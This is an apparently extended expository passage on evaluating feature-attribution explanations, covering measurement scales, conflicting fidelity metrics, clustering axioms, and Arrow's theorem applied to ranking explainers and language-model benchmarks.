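| Scale | Changes that preserve the meaning | Example | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling that keeps different things apart | blood type | same or different |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | places in a race | higher or lower |
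| Interval | a new unit and a new zero | temperature in Celsius | differences and averages |
| Ratio | a new unit | length | ratios |

A comparison is meaningful if it stays true under every permitted change to the scores. Comparisons between averages of ordinal scores fail this test. Suppose method A scores 0.90 on fidelity and 0.04 on stability, while method B scores 0.60 and 0.30. A has the higher mean, 0.47 to 0.45. If the stability scores only express an order, we can replace them with their square roots, 0.20 and 0.55, which keep the same order. B then has the higher mean, 0.57 to 0.55. Which method is better overall therefore depends on the formula for stability, though A has higher fidelity and lower stability in both cases.

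The same thing can happen with a single metric averaged over several inputs. A common fidelity metric removes the features that an explanation names and records how far the model's output falls. Researchers can express the output as a probability p or as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and both put outputs in the same order. Here are two methods, P and Q, tested on two images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Mean fall in probability | Mean fall in log-odds |
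|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before removal | 0.999 | 0.6 | | |
| After removing P's features | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.56 |
| After removing Q's features | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 2.39 |

Q scores better on probability, and P scores better on log-odds. A fall in probability has a natural zero and a natural unit, so the score is a valid measurement of that fall. But treating it as an amount of fidelity assumes that a fall from 0.999 to 0.799 shows exactly as much fidelity as a fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and that assumption needs an argument.

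### Do fidelity metrics give consistent results?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their tests from psychology. They trained a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy, and explained its outputs for 10,000 photographs with four methods, including SHAP and gradient × input. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph without using the network.

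They scored the resulting heat maps with three metrics. The first erases up to 100 pixels in turn, starting with the highest-rated, and averages the fall in the network's confidence. The second starts with the lowest-rated pixels, so a smaller fall is better. The third erases pixels individually and correlates each fall with the pixel's rating. They replaced erased pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

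To measure reliability, they treated each photograph as a judge who ranks the explanation methods, and calculated how far the judges agree:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

This statistic, Krippendorff's α, is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. With the edge detector included, the values were:

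| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated pixels first | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Lowest-rated pixels first | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Without the edge detector, the best value drops to 0.37.

These low values show that a method's average score is a poor guide to how well it will do on a new photograph. They don't prove that the metrics are noisy. Judges in a psychological test all mark the same essay, but each photograph has its own heat maps, and SHAP may really be the best method for one photograph and the worst for the next. Tomsett and colleagues considered retesting irrelevant because their network and explanation methods were deterministic, but the metrics also used random colours, so one could isolate the noise by scoring the same maps again with fresh colours.

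The choice of colour also changed the winner. When the highest-rated pixels were removed first, gradient × input came top with the average colour and SHAP came top with random colours. A researcher could therefore promote either method by picking the setting that suits it. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, lists this as one way of manipulating metrics, along with tuning an explanation to do well on one metric at the expense of fidelity. Fixing the settings before seeing any results would help, as would reporting results for every reasonable setting.

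### Consistent scores can still be wrong

When the lowest-rated pixels were replaced first, the edge detector was among the two best methods and gradient × input came last. An edge detector knows nothing about the network, so its maps can be faithful to it only by luck. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it does well because it gives low ratings to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information. The metric therefore partly measures how photographs look.

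A reliability test can't expose this kind of mistake, because a wrong ranking can still be consistent. The edge detector's rank was wrong, but it varied less from photograph to photograph than the ranks of the real methods did.

If several metrics measure the same construct, their scores should correlate. Across explanation methods, the single-pixel metric's correlation with the highest-first metric ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, and its correlation with the lowest-first metric ranged from −0.22 to −0.09. Tomsett and colleagues count both as disagreement. But a low score is good on the lowest-first metric, so unless they reversed its sign, the negative correlations are weak agreement. In that case, the troubling result is the correlation between the two deletion orders, which reached +0.77 for SHAP. Part of that correlation may arise because the network loses confidence in some photographs whichever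 pixels one erases, which raises both scores.

Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and they present the study as an illustration of what can go wrong. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) tested more metrics and datasets in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. They also found that different metrics seem to measure different things, and that results on one dataset may not carry over to another.

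Later work tests the metrics themselves more systematically. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool that tests whether a metric's scores barely change when researchers add slight noise, and whether they do change when researchers seriously disrupt the input or the model. Neither test requires knowing the correct explanation, which makes the tool widely usable but also means that a metric can pass without being valid. For example, a score for how closely a heat map follows the outlines in a photograph could be steady under slight noise and change once the network is scrambled, even though it doesn't measure fidelity.

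### Noisy instruments or different questions?

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that fidelity metrics also disagree on tabular data such as loan applications. Metrics that disagree can all be right only if they measure different things, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that fidelity metrics do.

Its main example is a model with four yes-or-no features, all switched on, and an output of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three popular metrics then assess an attribution:

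- *Infidelity*, in this example, is the average squared gap between the attributions and those four falls.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall in output when only the two highest-rated features stay on.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in output when those two features go off.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
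| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. Noise can't be the reason, because all the numbers are exact. The first feature matters a great deal when the others are on, but the first two features alone produce an output of only 1.

The paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanations. A list of two features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Fidelity requires an explanation to be true but doesn't specify which of these meanings it has. If that is right, a low correlation between sufficiency and comprehensiveness doesn't show that either is a bad measure, and averaging the two won't bring the score closer to a true value.

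The argument covers only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs for different inputs. Fidelity to the network's internal steps is a different concept, and people who use retraining tests may also have a different concept in mind. A retraining test erases the highest-rated features from the training data, trains a new model and checks how much accuracy it loses. Training on erased inputs reduces the shift away from familiar data when the model is tested. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, calls this shift a major concern with tests that don't retrain. But the retraining test examines a different model from the one being explained. If the data record height in both centimetres and inches and the original model uses only centimetres, the retrained model can switch to inches and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation fails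 the test.

There are so many metrics that it is hard to keep track of such differences. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues usefully sorts metrics into 41 groups, organised around seven desired qualities that include fidelity, parsimony and plausibility. Each group contains metrics that work in similar ways, but they may still disagree. Replacing pixels with the average colour is very similar to replacing them with random colours, yet different methods scored best under each.

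### Measuring the conflict between two metrics

In *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, Decker and Tresp (2026) use an incompatibility index to measure how far two criteria systematically conflict for each input. They also use a generalised eigen-analysis to find where in an attribution the tradeoff is concentrated. They applied both methods to image classifiers.

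A small example shows how to locate a tradeoff between two metrics. Suppose one criterion penalises an attribution (φ₁, φ₂) by (φ₁ − 3)² + (φ₂ − 1)² and another penalises it by φ₁². Either penalty can be zero, but their sum is at least 4.5, with the minimum at (1.5, 1). The criteria conflict only over the first feature, because φ₂ can take its ideal value of 1 without increasing the second penalty. When the penalties mix the features, one can use a generalised eigen-analysis to look for combinations of features along which one penalty is large compared with the other.

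This works for penalties that are squared distances of some kind. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) shows that infidelity and a common stability metric both have this form, so the idea applies to metrics in use. Knowing where two criteria conflict can save a researcher from looking for an explanation that does well on both, but it doesn't settle which criterion should take priority.

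### Axioms for the score instead of the procedure

Research on clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups, faced a similar difficulty. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), Jon Kleinberg considered procedures that take the distances between points and return a grouping. He proposed three axioms:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
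- *Richness*: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- *Sharpening* (Kleinberg's own name for it is consistency): moving points closer within groups and further apart between groups leaves the grouping unchanged.

No procedure satisfies all three. Richness means that a procedure puts all the points in one group for some set of distances, and each point in its own group for another set. If we scale down the second set until every distance is smaller than the smallest distance in the first, scale invariance means that each point still has its own group. But we could get the same distances by moving the points in the single group closer together, so by sharpening they must all stay in one group.

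Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the problem came from applying these axioms to the clustering procedure. They applied them instead to a score for the quality of a grouping. Sharpening then requires only that a grouping's score not fall when its groups become tighter and further apart, and richness requires that, for every grouping, some set of distances gives it the top score.

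These axioms are compatible. One score that satisfies them divides the smallest distance between points in different groups by the largest distance between points in the same group. (It leaves out the two trivial groupings, with one group for everything or one for each point. Leaving those out would not rescue Kleinberg's axioms if there are four or more points.)

An example with four points shows why the change helps. Let a, b and c be 2 apart from each other and 5 from d. The best grouping puts a, b and c together, with a score of 5/2 = 2.5. Now move a and b to within 0.1 of each other. The old grouping still scores 2.5, but putting a and b together and leaving c and d on their own now scores 2/0.1 = 20. Kleinberg's axiom forbids the procedure from switching to this new grouping, while the axiom for scores allows it because the old grouping's score has not fallen.

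The same can be done for explainers. One can require that an explanation's score never rise when its error grows or when it uses more features, rather than require the explanation to be both exact and short. Subtracting the error and a small penalty per feature from zero gives such a score for any model. But the conflict remains. For the light with ten switches, the highest-scoring additive explanation assigns no effect to any switch. Similarly, one could score a ranking of two features by the share of equally good models that agree with it. If the models are evenly split, both orders score one half. A low top score at least shows the user how severe the conflict is, which an impossibility theorem doesn't. But better scoring can't help an applicant who receives identical attributions from two models that behave differently, as in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.

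Compatible axioms also leave many scores to choose from. Squaring the clustering score above gives another that satisfies all the same axioms, so the axioms don't even fix a scale for averaging scores.

### What should the score measure?

Most existing metrics reflect the view that a good explanation has certain fixed properties, such as fidelity, stability and sparsity. One advantage is that anyone can compute the scores without recruiting users. But methods may be designed for different purposes. For example, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the plain gradient fails completeness, although it was never designed to divide the output among the input features.

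*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) objects that such properties are sanity checks and don't define a correct explanation. It argues against fidelity metrics using *suppressor variables*, which improve a prediction without being predictive themselves. For example, blood pressure may predict a disease while age doesn't, but normal blood pressure depends on age, so adjusting the reading for age improves a model's prediction.

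In the simplest example, the target Y is independent of a feature X₂, and the other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features to recover Y exactly. Suppose Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability and X₂ follows a standard normal distribution. If a metric replaces X₂ with its average of zero, the model outputs Y − X₂, which has the right sign only 84% of the time. The metric therefore gives a higher score to an explanation that credits X₂, even though X₂ alone gives no information about Y. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all credit such features. A doctor might then reject a sound model because it seems to rely on something unrelated to the disease, or a scientist might look for a link that doesn't exist.

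Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem first, state what a correct answer would be, and test methods on artificial data for which they know that answer. One proposed standard of correctness is that only features associated with the target should get credit. The published version of their paper, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), lists this standard among its keywords as the "Statistical Association Property".

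That standard is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the disease. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if the age field is corrupted needs an explanation that credits age, because the model reads it. The standard also handles interactions poorly. In the example of two switches and one light, neither switch alone is associated with the light, so applying the standard to one feature at a time would credit neither. Crediting features that are jointly associated with the target would include the switches, but it would also include X₂, since X₁ and X₂ jointly determine Y.

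Artificial data may also be unlike the data people care about. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes a compromise that arranges four real photographs of different classes in a mosaic and checks how much of the positive attribution for a class falls on photographs of that class. However, the correct explanation is still only partly known. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation for the class "boat" may highlight the water in a photograph of a swimming dog.

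Moshkovitz and colleagues would judge explanations by whether they help people do a stated task. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, 35% had used quantitative metrics, and 12% had run user studies. Of the conference papers in their other survey, 56% claimed to evaluate fidelity and 11% included a user study. (The language model that did the counting agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers.)

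They would keep automatic metrics but treat the usefulness of a property such as stability or sparsity as a hypothesis about a particular task. A lender could test whether applicants who see an explanation are better at predicting which changes would get them a loan, then check which metrics predict that improvement. Those metrics could replace further user studies on the same task. Fidelity metrics might not pass this test, since ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, describes a study in which some differences in correctness didn't affect people's understanding.

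If explanations are scored by how well users perform a task, a trivial explainer can also score well. If a model is right 95% of the time and its users are right 80% of the time, the message "trust the model" will improve their decisions without explaining anything. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people accept predictions more readily when an explanation comes with them, often without examining the explanation. A fair study would therefore have to include cases where the model is wrong and check whether the explanation helps users notice the errors.

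### How far a purpose settles the metric

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a case where the explanation's purpose is unusually clear. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley attributions, using an approved applicant as the baseline. The paper proves that, for notices of a fixed length, this is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a particular fidelity metric.

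Official guidance and the law's purpose both favour a baseline close to the cut-off. The guidance lists comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score as one acceptable method, and a notice should show people where they fell short. The bank's researchers allowed for such a baseline, but their illustration used a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

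They don't settle how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

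Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but make others wrong. If two factors are both bad, and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. A notice based on single corrections would therefore list neither factor as a cause of the penalty.

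## Can several criteria be combined into one ranking of methods?

Suppose a bank has settled on one good score each for fidelity, stability and sparsity, and uses them to compare three explainers, A, B and C. The scores produce these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A | B | C |
| Stability | B | C | A |
| Sparsity | C | A | B |

An obvious way to combine the criteria is a majority vote, with the criteria as voters and the explainers as candidates. A beats B on fidelity and sparsity, B beats C on fidelity and stability, and C beats A on stability and sparsity. Whichever explainer the bank picks, another is better on two of the three criteria. If the bank compares two explainers first and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the order of comparisons decides the result.

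The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. If three criteria ranked three explainers at random, the probability of a cycle would be 1 in 18, and it grows with the number of explainers.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take one ranking from each voter and return a single overall ranking, possibly with ties. Translated to explainers, it involves four conditions:

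- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- *Pareto*: if A ranks above B on every criterion, A ranks above B overall.
- *Independence*: the overall order of A and B depends only on their order on each criterion, and not on where any other explainer ranks.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no criterion such that ranking higher on it always means ranking higher overall.

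With at least three explainers and two criteria, no rule satisfies all four.

The cycle above contains the main step of a proof. Suppose that whenever fidelity and stability agree on a pair, the overall ranking matches them. Both rank B above C, so B must rank above C overall. If A ranks above C overall, the ranking matches fidelity against the other two criteria, which both place C above A. Otherwise C ranks at least as high as A, so B, which ranks above C, also ranks above A, and the ranking matches stability against the other two. Either way, the overall order of one pair matches a single criterion against the other two, and by independence it will do so whenever the criteria split the same way on that pair.

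That criterion must then decide every other pair too. Suppose it is fidelity, which has put A above C. Suppose also that fidelity ranks the methods A, C, B, while the other criteria rank C above both A and B. In the overall ranking, A is above C because fidelity decides that pair, and C is above B by Pareto, so A is above B. This holds however the other criteria order A and B, so fidelity decides that pair as well, and similar cases cover the rest. With more criteria, the proof starts with the group of all of them, which is decisive by Pareto, and repeatedly narrows it to a smaller decisive group until only one criterion, the dictator, remains.

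Every rule that works only with rankings therefore has to give something up:

| Rule | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Unrestricted domain (some rankings produce cycles) |
| Average rank | Independence |
| Fidelity first, other criteria only to break ties | Non-dictatorship |
| Alphabetical order | Pareto |

The flaw in average ranks is easy to overlook. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate it with AI models as candidates and nine test tasks as voters. Four tasks rank three models P, Q, R, another three rank them Q, R, P, and the last two rank them R, P, Q. Counting one win for each model beaten on each task, which is equivalent to averaging ranks, P and Q tie for first place with 10 wins each. A fourth model then joins without changing the order of the other three on any task.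 It loses to Q on all nine tasks but to P on only six, so Q now leads P by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17, which doesn't affect the result.)

### The same problem with scientific theories

Philosophers of science have debated whether Arrow's theorem applies to choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many reasonable ways to weigh these virtues. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that if each virtue supplies only a ranking of the theories, Arrow's theorem implies that there are no acceptable rules for combining the rankings, rather than many.

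One response is to make accuracy the dictator and use the other virtues only to break ties. Okasha rejects this because the theory that fits the data best may be fitting noise. A bank that put fidelity first would have a similar problem, since a difference of 0.001 in a noisy fidelity score would outweigh any gain in sparsity.

Okasha prefers the economist Amartya Sen's solution, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. This helps only if the sizes are at least partly comparable across criteria. If each criterion has an interval scale with its own unit and zero, the impossibility remains. It disappears if all the criteria share one interval scale. It also disappears if each criterion has its own ratio scale and no score is negative, because one can then multiply the scores.

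In the previous section, one method scored 0.90 on fidelity and 0.04 on stability, and the other scored 0.60 and 0.30. Adding the scores ranks the first method higher, but it would rank the second higher if the researcher marked stability out of 100 instead of out of 1. Multiplying the scores gives 0.036 and 0.18, so the second method's product is five times the first's whatever the units. Okasha's example of ranking by multiplication is Bayesian inference, which multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the evidence.

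Stegenga (2015), in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that this solution often works. Nobody has a ratio scale for fruitfulness, and even numerical measures can be conventional. Accuracy scores usually sum squared errors, but they could equally well sum fourth powers. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha answers that the virtues don't need a common scale, as the multiplication rule shows, but agrees that the solution works only for some choices. The point about fourth powers is serious for explainers because many fidelity metrics use squared errors, and changing the power can change the order of the products.

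Even where the sizes are comparable, the solution brings back Kuhn's problem, as Okasha acknowledges. Multiplying fidelity by stability satisfies the remaining conditions, but so does multiplying fidelity by the square of stability, which means someone still has to decide how much each criterion should count.

Stegenga also asks how to count the criteria that act as voters. "Simplicity" could be one virtue or several, such as having few parameters and being easy to calculate with. Stegenga thinks an impossibility result will hold on any reasonable count, but the count can change the result of a vote. If the bank used three nearly identical fidelity metrics alongside one metric each for stability and sparsity, the explainer with higher fidelity would win every comparison by at least three votes to two. This would remove the cycle, but only by making fidelity a dictator.

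*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* avoids the impossibility by giving theories grades instead of ranks. If "good" means the same for fidelity as for sparsity, a bank could, for example, choose the explainer whose worst grade is highest. The difficulty is justifying the assumption that grades mean the same thing across criteria.

### Rankings that could not have been different

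Michael Morreau objected to a different part of Okasha's argument, the assumption of an unrestricted domain. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, no new observation could have made it less simple. Simplicity can therefore rank a given set of theories in only one way, and a rule for combining criteria doesn't need to handle rankings that can't occur.

Okasha accepts this but replies that the remaining cases may still be varied enough to cause an impossibility. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013), an earlier paper by Morreau, likewise concludes that variants of Arrow's theorem with weaker assumptions constrain theory choice to some extent. Okasha also reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, which covers two criteria that never produce ties, when the ranking by one of them is fixed. Acceptable rules exist in this case, but among any three theories, at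 least one pair is always decided by a single criterion.

The sparsity ranking can be fixed in the same way. An explainer that always returns three features is sparser than one that always returns ten, whatever model the bank trains. If fidelity is the only other criterion, the bank could always rank the sparsest explainer first and order the others by fidelity. This rule satisfies Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, but few people would want to use it, because the sparsest explainer would come first even if its fidelity were terrible.

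### How common are cycles in practice?

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that some combination of rankings causes trouble. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such combinations in the results of 22 language models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. Their voters were metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length. On formal logic they found exactly the cycle from the start of this section:

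| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Answer length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This overstates how common cycles are, because 22 models form 1,540 groups of three and a subject counts if even one group is cyclic. When Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

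The 93.65% is also too optimistic because most sets of metrics contain near-duplicates. Four of the six metrics are versions of accuracy that differ only in how closely the model's answer must match the correct one. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the share of consistent rankings falls to 80.84%.

Average ranks avoid cycles but depend on which models are included. Gordienko and colleagues could reverse the order of two models in 44 subjects by adding another model. In world history, they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking. Claude-3-Opus dropped from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, partly because Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5.

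### When majority voting works

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting with an odd number of voters never produces a cycle if the rankings are *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged along a line so that each voter ranks candidates lower the further they are from the voter's favourite point in either direction. With three candidates, it is enough that one of them never comes last, because that candidate can be placed in the middle. The rankings that produced the cycle don't meet this condition, because each explainer comes last in one of them.

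The previous section's example of three attributions scored by infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness passes this test. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) never came last. It beats each of the others on two of the metrics, and the full majority ranking is consistent. However, the vote doesn't show that this attribution is the best explanation, because one of those it beats, (12, 3, 2, 1), gives the exact effect of switching off each feature.

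Gordienko and colleagues give two other conditions that rule out cycles. One is that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. The other, which again needs an odd number of metrics, is that any set of models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks the whole first group either above or below the whole second group. At least one of the three conditions held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics.

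The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Gordienko and colleagues tested 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Only 4 met one of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking was inconsistent. When no model beats all the others, they recommend reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. In the bank's case, that group contains all three explainers.

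### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how sensitive existing benchmarks are to details that should not matter, and compared this sensitivity with each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models differs between its tasks. For 11 benchmarks that combine rankings, they searched for weaker models that would most reorder the top fifth when added. In more than half of the benchmarks, they could move some model by at least half the length of that top group.

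In seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks, researchers replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which keeps the models in the same expected order on that task. The more diverse the benchmark, the more pairs of models changed places in the overall ranking (correlation 0.96).

These are worst cases, found by searching for the most damaging change. The search could replace 99% or more of a task's answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models' scores on that task and so has the same effect as giving it less weight. The experiment therefore mainly shows that weights matter when tasks produce different rankings. The same is true of explainers. If fidelity, stability and sparsity rank them differently, a benchmark that averages the three will depend on the weights.

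### Trying it on explainers

Both studies rank AI models rather than explainers, so their percentages may not hold for interpretability methods. But anyone with a table of explainer scores can run the same check. For example, a majority vote over the three ImageNet scores in the stability benchmark described earlier produces no cycle and gives the order Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME, GradientSHAP.

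The benchmark's own average puts GradientSHAP above LIME because LIME wins narrowly on two scores and loses heavily on the third. The vote doesn't take these margins into account, and averaging makes sense only if they are comparable across scores. Since all three scores measure stability, the result doesn't show whether cycles would appear if fidelity and sparsity were included.

### Reporting a partial order

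A researcher can also drop the requirement of a full ranking and place one explainer above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule satisfies Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, and never produces a cycle. In the stability benchmark, which has four explainers, the rule places Grad-CAM above the other three and integrated gradients above GradientSHAP. It doesn't rank LIME relative to integrated gradients or GradientSHAP.

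However, the rule may rank very few pairs of explainers. It leaves the bank's three explainers unranked, and it ranks fewer pairs as the number of criteria grows. Twenty explainers form 190 pairs. If the criteria were unrelated, the rule would rank about 48 of those pairs with three criteria and about 3 with seven. Real criteria overlap, so the numbers should be higher, but a partial order is probably most useful for discarding the explainers that no purpose could justify.

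### Retrained models as voters

The Attribution Impossibility, the theorem about feature rankings across retrained models, looks like Arrow's theorem with models as voters and features as candidates. Caraker and colleagues tried to derive both from one general theorem and concluded that they share only a trivial observation. A voting rule in Arrow's theorem can return a different result when the voters' rankings change. Retraining stability requires one fixed ranking, so a single disagreement between two models creates a contradiction even with only two features, whereas Arrow's conditions are compatible when there are only two candidates.

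Caraker and colleagues suggest that Sen's "liberal paradox" may be a closer parallel. Sen showed that giving people the final say over certain pairs of options can conflict with the Pareto condition. Fidelity similarly requires the ranking to follow each model's order of the features. They leave this as an analogy, and it is loose because people in Sen's paradox decide different pairs, while the retrained models all determine the order of the same pairs, so their orders conflict even without the Pareto condition.

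Arrow's theorem applies to a researcher who ranks the features in each retrained model separately and then combines the rankings. With three features and three models, those rankings can form the same cycle as the bank's criteria. The theorem doesn't apply to DASH, which averages the attributions themselves and so uses their sizes. These sizes are easier to compare than fidelity and sparsity scores because every model's attributions are in the units of the same output.
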